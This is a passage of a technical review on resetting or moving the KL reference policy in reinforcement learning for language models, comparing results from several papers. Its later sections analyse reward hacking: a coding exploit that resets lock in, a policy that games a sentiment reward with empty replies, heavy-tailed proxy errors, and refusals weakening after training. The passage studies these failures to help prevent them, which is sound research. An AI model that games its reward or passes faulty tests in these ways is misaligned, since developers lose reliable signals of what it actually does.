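|---|---|
| None | 59.6 |
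| Clear the value network and optimizer state | 60.0 |
| New KL reference, same proxy | 67.5 |
| Full method with three proxies | 71.7 |

Clearing the optimizer state and the value network made almost no difference, while changing the reference produced about two thirds of the full method's gain. This is some evidence that the new reference, not the cleared optimizer, is the useful part of a hard reset. But the test used a short summarization task and a much larger β than NVIDIA's, so it doesn't rule out the optimizer as the cause of NVIDIA's recovery.

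The original reason for moving the reference was that a retrained proxy is most accurate near the current policy, so the penalty should hold the policy there. Moving the reference still helped with the old proxy, even though that reason does not apply to it.

### Sharp and flat optima

In the later paper, Ackermann and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from the idea that many hacks are narrow. For example, an automated judge might accept a wrong answer only when its brackets are arranged in one odd way, so a slightly different version gets no reward. A policy that depends on such a hack sits at a sharp optimum, where small changes to its weights cause a large drop in proxy reward, whereas at a flat optimum the same changes reduce it only slightly.

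They connect flatness to the accuracy of the proxy through a chain of three claims.

1. Training that keeps the gradient norm small (the length of the gradient vector) tends towards flat optima.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy seldom produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, any such pair is a mistake by the proxy.

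The last claim comes with a formula. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K. Let L be the fastest rate at which the true reward can change with distance, and s the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. Then, provided K is larger than Lδ, the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds that of the true reward by at least

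2·(s(K) − s(Lδ))²·P

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, this guaranteed error is about 0.013, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 for a proxy that guesses at random. Although sharp pairs imply that the proxy is wrong about them, their absence doesn't imply that it is right.

The proof of the second claim treats responses as points in a continuous space and the policy as a normal distribution over them. Neither assumption holds for text, as the researchers acknowledge, and the distance between two texts is hard to define. The case for the mechanism therefore depends mostly on measurements.

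In a run of Pythia 1B with resets, the researchers tracked the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's accuracy. For sharpness, they changed the policy's weights in 32 random ways and recorded the largest fall in proxy reward. For accuracy, they sampled new summaries from the policy, labelled pairs of them with the gold model and computed the proxy's loss on those pairs. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's loss all fell. The next stage then started from a policy whose summaries the proxy scored more accurately.

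The jump after a reset is expected, given the penalty. Near the end of a stage, the pull of the reward and the pull towards the reference roughly cancel, and a reset removes the pull towards the reference. For the later fall, the researchers point to Barrett and Dherin, who showed in 2021 that ordinary gradient descent has a slight built-in bias towards regions with small gradients. These runs used the Adam optimizer, which scales its updates differently and may not have that bias to the same degree.

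Gradients shrink whenever training converges, whether the optimum is sharp or flat, so the gradient norm alone would be poor evidence of flatness. The separate measurement of sharpness strengthens the case, but it shows only that flatness and accuracy moved together in one run. An abstract on the conference's website, titled *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that resets "implicitly use" gradient regularization. The paper's own abstract says that resets find flatter regions where the reward is more accurate, which is closer to what the measurements support. The paper's title also uses "Mitigates" instead of "Prevents".

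Resets also didn't make the proxy more reliable than it was at the start. In related runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the proxy's loss fell below its initial value only when the team penalized the gradient norm directly and strongly.

### Whether a weaker penalty would do the same

NVIDIA introduced resets to stop the KL term from dominating the loss. If resets helped only by relieving the penalty, a smaller β should work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues could test this closely, because k stages at strength β, each optimized exactly, reach the same optimum as one stage at β/k with the initial policy as the reference.

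They first trained Pythia 1B with a range of fixed penalties and compared the gold score with the KL distance from the starting policy. No fixed β matched the resets. This contradicts the idea that all penalties follow the same curve of gold score against KL, at least when the reference moves. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare different optimization methods, since a method can increase KL a lot through changes that don't affect the reward. But resets also reached a higher gold score outright, a comparison that doesn't rely on KL.

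A more detailed comparison tested resets at β = 0.3 against a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which the β/k rule makes equivalent to five stages. With a reset every 200 steps, six stages had ended by step 1,200, so the exact match would be β = 0.05, but 0.06 is close enough. At that point the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The closed form for the optimum predicted the proxy reward fairly well, but it can't explain the difference in gold reward, since two policies at the same optimum would also have the same gold reward. The runs must have reached different policies with similar proxy rewards.

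They also lowered the penalty to β/k in stage k while keeping the initial policy as the reference. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets, although the schedule and resets have the same exact optimum at the end of every stage.

They put the KL penalty directly in the loss, using the standard estimate from TRL, a public training library. The usual estimate in GRPO has the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) on average, and with that divergence, k stages at β aren't equivalent to one stage at β/k. For example, if the coding exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses is treated as a single choice, five stages at β = 0.3 would raise it to 99.9%, while one stage at β = 0.06 would raise it to 94%. So the schedule and the resets probably didn't have exactly the same target. This makes the test less precise, but it doesn't easily explain the result, because moving further towards responses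 the proxy scores highly normally causes hacking.

The team also varied the stage length in runs of 1,500 steps. Longer stages gave a better gold reward for a given distance from the start, and perhaps a higher final reward. This fits their account, in which the useful flattening happens only after the reward has levelled off. They chose 200 steps because training with 400 took too much compute. But longer stages also mean fewer resets (three in a 1,500-step run with 400-step stages, compared with seven with 200-step stages), so the total permitted movement changes with the stage length.

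Ackermann and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2025, in runs that retrained the proxy at the start of each stage. They suspected that PPO's value network needed time to become accurate again. GRPO has no value network, so this cannot explain the later result.

If stage length matters for the reason they give, schedules that change the reference after every batch, such as Moonshot's, would get little of this benefit. NVIDIA resets when scores stall, which would end a stage about when the flattening begins.

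### Penalizing the gradient directly

If resets are useful because they lead to flat optima, a trainer could seek such optima without a reference policy by using gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple γ of the squared gradient norm from the objective. To estimate the effect of this penalty with little compute, the trainer computes the gradient, moves the weights a very small distance along it, computes the gradient again and restores the weights. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the size of the move, estimates the direction that increases the norm.

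Gradient regularization adds little time to each step because generating the responses takes most of it. In the team's mathematics runs on eight processors, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the policy update took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularization and 0.06 seconds without it.

Ackermann and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions for chatbots. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preference labels and judged the final responses. The figures are percentage win rates against the responses that come with the dataset.

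| Qwen2.5 model | Initial policy | No regularization | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Resets no longer do better than a fixed reference here. The two methods are half a point apart on the two smaller models, and the fixed reference did 3.6 points better on the largest. Gradient regularization, without a KL penalty, did best at every size.

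The experiment's design may explain part of the change. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted only 500 steps, enough for two resets if each stage took the usual 200. The team also stopped each run early based on its win rate, which helps a policy with a fixed reference avoid the late decline that resets might have prevented. And the proxies were trained on fewer preference pairs, 43,008 for the 3B model and 86,016 for the others, well under a third of the number used for summarization.

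On summarization the ranking is reversed, and resets beat gradient regularization. In ablation runs with Pythia 1B, gradient regularization reached at most 58.4% across four values of γ. Resets had reached 78.1% on the same task, and the fixed reference 62.2%. The ablations were single runs, and the team may have tuned them less carefully than its main experiments. Still, if resets worked only because of flatness, penalizing the gradient directly should have come closer to their score.

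Using a recent reference probably helps in a way that weakening the penalty towards the initial policy does not. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is why the β/k schedule fell short: after a reset, the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the proxy proved accurate in the previous stage. If they are right, a moving reference still anchors the policy, but to a region reached through training that no person has reviewed. In these summarization runs, that region was usually good according to the gold model.

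### Dependence on the proxy's quality

The results differed a lot when the team repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times with the 1.5B model, including the initial fine-tuning, the preference data, the proxy and the choice of penalty strength.

| Repetition | Fixed reference | Resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
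| Average | 30.4 | 30.6 | 32.6 |

Resets did best only in the third repetition, which had the most accurate proxy, and came last in the other two. The researchers note that reward hacking is less common with an accurate proxy, so resets helped most where a developer would least need protection against hacking. But there were only three repetitions, and each also had a different initial policy. The summarization results don't fit this pattern neatly, because resets didn't improve the model that already did best with a fixed reference.

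Later work offers a reason why no treatment of the reference can fully make up for a weak proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model a policy that chooses among responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, using only M pairwise comparisons. They prove that its average gain in true reward is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

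where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K the permitted KL divergence from the initial policy and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise the limit. They then tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

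In this model a reset increases K but leaves M unchanged. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the ceiling on useful divergence by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. This ceiling doesn't translate directly into a stopping point for a training run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than picking the best of several samples for the same gain. The bound also assumes the best possible use of the comparisons, and a fixed reference may fall well short of it. So resets can improve the true reward without new labels, as they did for Pythia, but the preference data still limits how long that can continue.

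### Long reasoning runs and flat mistakes

These experiments differ from long reasoning runs in most ways that might matter. The summaries had at most 106 tokens, while NVIDIA's responses ran to 8,000 or 16,000. The largest model had 3 billion parameters. The values of β that the team tried with resets on summarization were 2,000 to 4,000 times the one in NVIDIA's first run, so the penalty was much stronger than in most reasoning recipes. Gao's team had also seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better, a reward hack that the 106-token limit mostly prevented.

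The reward also differs. The proposed mechanism concerns a learned proxy that is more accurate in some regions than in others, and a checker that compares a final number with the known answer is much less uneven. In the team's GSM8K experiments, gradient regularization scored higher than a fixed KL penalty or no regularization, with both the rule-based reward and the judge. But the reported comparison includes no runs with resets, so it doesn't directly test whether resets increase or reduce the hacking of a verifiable reward.

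Even for learned rewards, a gold model is an easier standard than human judgement. The gold model and the proxy are both neural networks trained to predict preferences, so they may share mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake gets a higher gold score, which counts as an improvement in the experiment. The design also doesn't capture cases where the labels people give differ from what they want.

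The researchers warn that a preference for flatness could cause reward hacking if the proxy is wrong across a broad, flat region, which would be an exception to their explanation. They didn't see this in their experiments and know of no proxy that behaves this way, but one isn't hard to imagine. Suppose a proxy gives high scores to any answer in a confident tone. A policy that always sounds confident keeps those scores however its wording varies, so small changes to its weights barely lower its proxy reward. The gradient norm would fall late in the stage, just as it does when the proxy is accurate, and the next reset would make the overconfident policy the new reference.

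## A reference that moves continuously

A reset turns the whole current policy into the new reference at once, including any fault it has just picked up. The alternative is to move the reference a little at a time, by making its weights an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. At each update the trainer keeps a fraction η of the reference's old weights and takes the rest from the policy:

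reference weights ← η × reference weights + (1 − η) × policy weights

With η = 0 the reference resets fully to the current policy at every update, and with η = 1 it never moves. At η = 0.99, the weights in the average have a mean age of about 100 updates. If the policy deteriorates for 20 updates, a full reset at that point copies the deteriorated policy, while the moving average gives the weights from those 20 updates a total share of about 18%.

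### TR-DPO and WARP

The idea reached language models through preference training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) applied it to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses without sampling from the policy. DPO's loss depends on how much more strongly the policy favors the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference does, and its gradient shrinks as that difference grows. Moving the reference closer to the policy reduces the difference and makes the gradient larger again. The paper tested this method, called TR-DPO, both with a moving average and with a full reset of the reference to the current policy at a fixed interval of steps.

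With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the moving-average version to ordinary DPO, 42.4% to 32.4%. With 6.9 billion parameters, the moving average lost to ordinary DPO, 35.0% to 40.6%, while resets every 512 steps narrowly beat ordinary DPO. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both methods raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 18% to about 27%. Neither method was consistently better than the other. In the Pythia runs, the moving average gave the current policy's weights 60% of the total at every step, so the reference was only one or two steps old, compared with an average of 256 steps under resets.

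Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that, at the same distance from the starting model, GPT-4 rated models trained with an updated reference higher, and that lowering β did not produce the same improvement. Ackermann and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with GRPO and a gold reward model.

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) brought the moving average to reinforcement learning from human feedback, to ease the conflict between staying near the initial policy and raising the reward. It merges the weights of policies at three stages and uses a moving average as the reference for the KL penalty. The idea has since spread beyond language models. For example, *EMAgnet* (2026) applies it to self-play in games.

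### How far the reference lags behind

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, brought the moving reference to reasoning models and worked out how it behaves during training. Call the policy's weights θ, the reference's weights φ, and the difference between them the lag, δ = θ − φ. Suppose the reward pushes the policy with the same gradient g at every step, and let α be the learning rate. For a small lag, the KL divergence is roughly ½δᵀFδ. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in its weights. The penalty's gradient is then Fδ, and one training step makes two changes:

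θ_new = θ + α(g − βFδ)

φ_new = ηφ + (1 − η)θ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the new lag:

δ_new = (η − αβF)δ + αg

The matrix F splits into independent directions, each with its own eigenvalue λ, so it is enough to follow one direction. At every step the lag shrinks by the multiplier η − αβλ and then grows by αg. It settles down only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The multiplier is always below 1, so the lag is stable in every direction if

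αβλ_max < 1 + η

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. When αβλ lies between η and 1 + η, the multiplier is negative and the lag swings back and forth before it settles.

Setting δ_new equal to δ gives the steady lag, αg/(1 − η + αβλ). Putting this back into the policy's update shows how far the policy advances per step:

αg × (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ)

Without a penalty, the policy would advance by αg. A moving reference therefore slows the policy by a constant factor but does not limit its total movement. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the factor is zero, so the policy stops at a distance of g/(βλ) from where it started.

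Suppose αg is 1 unit per step, αβλ is 0.01 and η is 0.99. The lag settles at 50 units and the policy moves at half speed. The table gives the policy's distance from the initial weights.

| Steps | No penalty | Fixed reference | Reset every 200 steps | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 63 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 433 | 525 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 4,330 | 5,025 |

Resets and the moving average have nearly the same long-run effect here. With the moving average, the KL term levels off once the lag is steady, so someone watching only that term would miss the continuing drift. After 1,000 steps the policy is 50 units from the reference and 525 from the start. KL grows roughly with the square of the difference in weights, so the KL from the starting policy would be about 110 times the logged value if that approximation still held that far out.

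Suppose the developers correct the reward after 1,000 steps, so that g drops to zero. The policy falls back a little, the reference catches up, and they meet at 500 units. A fixed reference would pull the policy back to zero.

The model's stability condition doesn't carry over directly to Zhang and Ba's learning rate of 0.000001 and β of 0.001, because real gradients change as the policy learns and they trained with Adam, which rescales every update.

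They also updated the average only once every ten training steps. At η = 0.99, the initial policy still makes up 61% of the reference's weights after 500 steps. After 10,400 steps, the length of the R1-Zero run, its share would be 0.003%. In a short run, such a reference is still largely the initial policy, which may be part of why it works.

### What the moving reference adds

Zhang and Ba's mathematics experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that NVIDIA and the JustRL team also started from. Ordinary GRPO with a fixed reference scored 50.8% on OlympiadBench, and their method scored 53.9%. The average over six benchmarks was 43.0% before training, 50.3% with GRPO and 52.8% with their method. Their method also did better than GRPO when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, so the gain didn't come only from concentrating on answers the model already favoured.

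Their method also uses a more precise KL estimator called Top-k KL. At each position in a response, it computes the divergence exactly for the k most likely tokens (32 in the main runs) and estimates the remainder from one extra sampled token. They attribute the mathematics result to both changes together in the abstract, but to the moving reference in the discussion of the experiments.

The second experiment separates them properly. Qwen2.5-3B was trained to answer questions using a search engine and tested on seven datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Scores are percentages.

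| Method | HotpotQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| Moving reference, usual estimator | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Moving reference, Top-k KL(π‖π_ref) | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| The same, plus an entropy term | 45.6 | 42.5 |
| Moving reference, Top-k KL(π_ref‖π) | 45.8 | 42.3 |

The headline gain on HotpotQA is 16.1 points, from 29.7% to 45.8%, and the moving reference alone accounts for 4.8 of them. On average, it accounts for 4.0 of the 5.6 points gained on the three datasets of simpler questions, but only 3.4 of the 15.4 points gained on the four whose questions require several steps.

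Precision alone doesn't explain the rest either, since top-k KL in the usual direction, KL(π‖π_ref), added only 1.6 points to the average. The large gain came from reversing the direction or from adding a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens. Both probably help by keeping the policy from narrowing too early, and Zhang and Ba measured higher entropy with the reversed direction for most of training. The reversed run also used half the learning rate of the others, which slightly confounds that comparison.

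The ARMOR team's failed penalties used only the policy's own samples. Top-k KL(π_ref‖π) compares the two models at each position on the k tokens with the highest probability under the reference, whether or not the policy sampled them. It can therefore detect that the policy has abandoned one of the reference's likely continuations, at any point the policy still reaches.

Zhang and Ba also report that they needed a small KL penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of the model's weights. Such a penalty isn't always needed, since JustRL trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 4,000 steps without one.

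### Why the usual estimator follows a different divergence

Both *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) and Zhang and Ba show why GRPO's usual KL estimator gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) when it is placed in the loss.

1. For a sampled token, the estimate is q − log q − 1, where q is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's.
2. The training software differentiates this while treating the sampled token as fixed. The result is (1 − q)·∇log π.
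3. Averaged over the policy's samples, the part with 1 vanishes, because the probabilities always sum to one.
4. In the other part, multiplying by q replaces the policy's probabilities with the reference's. What remains is −Σ π_ref·∇log π, summed over all tokens, and this is exactly the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π).

The intended gradient is the average of log(π/π_ref)·∇log π. Step 2 gives a different gradient because it leaves out how a change in the policy changes which tokens the policy samples. Using the plain log ratio in the loss is even worse, because its gradient averages to zero and adds only noise.

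How much this matters depends on how far the policy has moved. For a choice between one token and all others, the values below show how strongly each gradient pulls the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) back towards the reference, as a multiple of β.

| Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Intended pull | Pull from the usual estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
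| 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.73 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the policy has almost stopped using an alternative that the reference used half the time. The usual estimator resists this change about 70 times as strongly as intended, though in rare, large corrections. In the third row, the policy has adopted something the reference hardly ever did, such as the exploit in the earlier coding example, and the usual estimator resists this less than a third as strongly as intended.

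### Effects on stability and performance

Shah and colleagues compared four arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a fixed reference and β between 0.05 and 1. Subtracting the plain log ratio from the reward, as in early human-feedback training, gives the intended gradient for the whole response, and training was stable. Putting the plain log ratio in the loss made some runs unstable on both models. Subtracting the usual GRPO estimate from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried.

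GRPO popularized putting the usual KL estimate in the loss. This was stable despite its biased gradient, but it scored lower than putting the log ratio in the reward. At β = 0.05, the log ratio's relative advantage on Qwen was about 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. On Llama, it was 16% and 4%, respectively.

Some of this gap may come from the penalty's strength more than its bias. The same β has a much stronger effect under one gradient than under the other, and both setups did better with a smaller β. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and KL(π_ref‖π) during training, and say that neither directly explains the difference in scores.

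Shah and colleagues advise putting the penalty in the reward, but Zhang and Ba advise against it. This placement penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token, which Zhang and Ba consider unhelpful for long responses. Their evidence is that WARP, which works this way, averaged 10.6% in the search experiment, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. But the untrained model scored 5.9%, which suggests that the WARP run barely learned, and the two methods differ in more than where they put the penalty. Shah and colleagues changed only the KL term, so their result is better evidence on where to put it, though their mathematics responses were at most 1,024 tokens long.

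The penalty was more clearly useful in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from responses that older versions of it wrote. Runs without a penalty became unstable in this setting, and both the log ratio in the reward and the usual estimate in the loss prevented the instability. Shah and colleagues didn't test reference resets themselves, but they say, citing Bartoldson and colleagues, that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

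These findings mean that stable training in long GRPO runs with the usual KL estimate in the loss does not show that the penalty worked as described. The penalty helped preserve old behaviour, though noisily, and did little to discourage new behaviour. The estimator in ProRL v2 largely avoids this problem.

The bias is smaller when the reference is more recent. When the policy is close to the reference, the two divergences have the same quadratic approximation, which is why the pulls agree in the first row of the table. In a run with resets, the bias is negligible just after each reset and grows as the policy moves away. It should matter most with a fixed reference, which Shah and colleagues used, so their scores probably overstate the harm to runs that reset often.

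## What safety-relevant caution survives a reset

A reference policy might protect three things that matter for safety: behaviour in the range where the reward is accurate, trained refusals and similar habits, and human-readable reasoning.

| What developers want to keep | Fixed reference | Reset reference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour where the reward is accurate | Holds the policy near the initial policy if β is large | Holds it near the latest snapshot | Small summarization runs, where resets usually helped |
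| Refusals and other safety habits | Little direct protection unless the training data includes safety prompts | The same, and each reset accepts any loss so far | Safety scores for several models, including DeepSeek-R1 |
| Readable reasoning | Helps if the initial policy reasons readably and β is large | Each reset accepts the current style | Mostly DeepSeek's observations of R1-Zero |

The KL penalty gives refusals little direct protection because it applies only to prompts in the training data. In a run on mathematics and code, it never compares the policy with its reference on a request for help with a crime. Training can still change the policy's refusals, because the same weights produce all of its answers, but the penalty doesn't measure that change.

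Scores in *DeepSeek-R1* suggest that a habit can fade when the reward doesn't depend on it. R1-Zero scored 46.6 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows format instructions, while its base model scored 58.6. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose slightly from 87.1 to 88.8. R1-Zero's training included 25 resets, but the KL penalty was so weak (β = 0.001) that a fixed reference might have allowed the same decline on IFEval.

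### How a reset can lock in an exploit

The main safety argument against resets is that each one builds whatever the policy has just learned into the reference. If that includes an exploit, the KL penalty no longer discourages the exploit and instead discourages unlearning it.

In the earlier coding example, with β = 0.5, the exploit grew from 0.1% of responses to 29% in three stages. Suppose the developers then give the exploit a reward of −1 and every other response 0. The best policy uses the exploit about 0.01% of the time if the reference is still the initial policy, but 5.2% of the time if the reference is the policy from the end of stage 3. Getting from 29% back to 0.1% takes three stages, as many as the exploit took to grow.

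When β is very small, the KL penalty does little to discourage the policy from unlearning an exploit. At β = 0.0001, completely abandoning an exploit that the reference uses 75% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.00014 points of reward, which any corrected reward would outweigh. But a fixed reference would barely have restrained the exploit at that β either, so resets remove the most protection when β is large enough for a fixed reference to provide some.

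A corrected reward can also fail to produce a training signal. If all 16 responses to a prompt use the exploit and all fail once the developers repair the tests, every advantage is zero. Only the KL penalty towards an older reference would then move the policy away from the exploit on that prompt, and a reset removes that pull. Trainers that skip such prompts, as *DAPO* does, lose it even with a fixed reference.

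### Time to notice and go back

Even so, each stage limits how fast the policy changes, so developers have time to test it and return to an earlier version. In the example, the exploit makes up 0.7% of responses after the first stage. A tester who checked 500 responses to that prompt would have about a 97% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, well before it reached 75%.

The KL penalty helps testers catch an exploit before it spreads only if β is fairly large and the testers recognize the exploit. At β = 0.0001, the penalty adds almost no delay, and stages as long as R1-Zero's give a behaviour plenty of time to spread between resets.

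Developers need to save the matching reference policy with each checkpoint so that they can restore both when they roll back. If they return to the policy from the end of stage 1 but keep the reference from stage 3, the KL penalty pulls the restored policy towards the exploit they are trying to remove.

A reset reference may also keep the policy where the reward is accurate, as Ackermann and colleagues suggest for their summarization runs. They could check this with a gold model, but in an ordinary run the only evidence is usually the same reward that was used to select the snapshot.

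### Whether a fixed reference was protective

The case against resets assumes that a fixed reference protects against a faulty reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that it does so only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is fairly good. If both are poor, a strong KL penalty keeps the policy poor, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy's errors. The paper therefore argues for correcting the reward itself.

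In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that even a tight KL penalty keeping a policy close to a model trained to imitate people can fail. They study an idealized imitator that gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it was trained on, with more weight on shorter programs.

1. When something happens that the imitator has never seen before, it can't rule out that people would respond in an unfamiliar way.
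2. For every program that predicts human behaviour, another makes the same predictions until the new event and then switches to maximizing reward.
3. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the shorter one's weight.
4. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 0.69Δ nats from the imitator, however long it then runs.

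A switch that adds 100 bits would add at most 69 nats of KL divergence over the policy's lifetime. More human data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The result is about an imitator that no computer can run, so it is uncertain whether it applies to language models.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base model Mixtral-8x7B. Their policy played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, and its reward was the positive sentiment of a simulated student's replies. They built the policy so that its total divergence from Mixtral couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation, instead of using an ordinary KL penalty.

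With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to give empty responses. The student then replied with empty responses too, and the sentiment model scored each of these as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The first few empty responses used most of the KL budget, because Mixtral, the original model, readily continued the pattern once it had started. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teaching to the trained policy's in 89% of comparisons. Empty responses were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total KL budget.

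These limits were much tighter than those in most reasoning runs. At β = 0.001, raising the reward from 0 to 1 offsets the penalty on up to 1,000 nats of KL, fifty times the larger limit, so the penalty would easily allow a similar switch within a single stage. Resets would matter more under the 10-nat limit, where the policy only partly switched to silence. A reset would have allowed another 10 nats, probably enough to complete the switch.

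Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show a different failure, in which the policy barely moves away from its reference. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can raise its average proxy reward without limit by occasionally producing responses with enormous errors. This requires almost no KL and brings no gain in true reward.

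For example, suppose the reference's chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³ when t is large. Raising that chance to 1/t adds at least about one point to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence from the reference is about 0.013 nats when t is 1,000 and about 0.00003 nats when t is a million. If the reference's chance were exp(−t) instead, the same change would keep the divergence near 1 nat for large t. Resetting the reference makes little difference to the failure in the heavy-tailed (1/t³) case, because the penalty is already close to zero without a reset.

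Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked.

A verifiable reward between 0 and 1 rules out failures in which a single response earns an enormous reward, but the policy can still learn ordinary exploits, such as passing faulty tests. With the small β used in most reasoning runs, a fixed reference offers little protection against these exploits, so resetting it removes little protection.

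### Refusals after training with verifiable rewards

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards weakens refusals. They gave 1,418 harmful or contentious prompts to six models trained this way, to two trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and to the models they all started from. On average, the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

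The average hides a difference between starting models. These rates weight all 1,418 prompts equally, which reproduces both averages.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics, GRPO | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
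| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The whole improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before training. The other four models got worse, with their harmful-answer rates rising by 2.4 points on average. The 32-billion-parameter model had the largest increase. On the biggest set of prompts, its rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference of about four standard errors.

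Reinforcement learning reduced refusals far less than supervised fine-tuning did, but the models that refused most often before training did refuse less afterward. For those models, the title's claim that this training "maintains safety guardrails" is somewhat too strong.

The study also doesn't show that the KL penalty limited the damage. Cho and colleagues used very weak penalties, with β = 0.0001 for their own 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion one, and stopped training early. They report no matching run without a penalty. Training on the policy's own samples, which tends to keep a model near its original behaviour, could explain much of the difference from supervised fine-tuning.

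*Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared OLMo-2-7B before and after training with verifiable rewards. The trained version did better on ordinary questions but was less robust when someone inserted an irrelevant task into the prompt. This tests resistance to manipulation, and a model could fail it while still refusing every openly harmful request.

### Bounds measured from a moving reference

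Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why refusals should survive. They treat each response as following one of a finite set of reasoning paths. On a given prompt, a path has a chance g of earning the reward and a chance s of being safe. The best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each path by w = exp(g/β), and the average safety then changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where both the covariance and the average are under the reference. The paper states this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but it is the exact change. If safety and success are independent under the reference, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

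This independence result holds after any number of exactly optimized stages, because each stage reweights the paths by success alone and so leaves safety independent of success under the new reference. After k stages with the same reward, the formula still works from the initial policy if w is replaced by exp(k·g/β). If unsafe paths succeed slightly more often, though, the larger exponent can increase the loss of safety.

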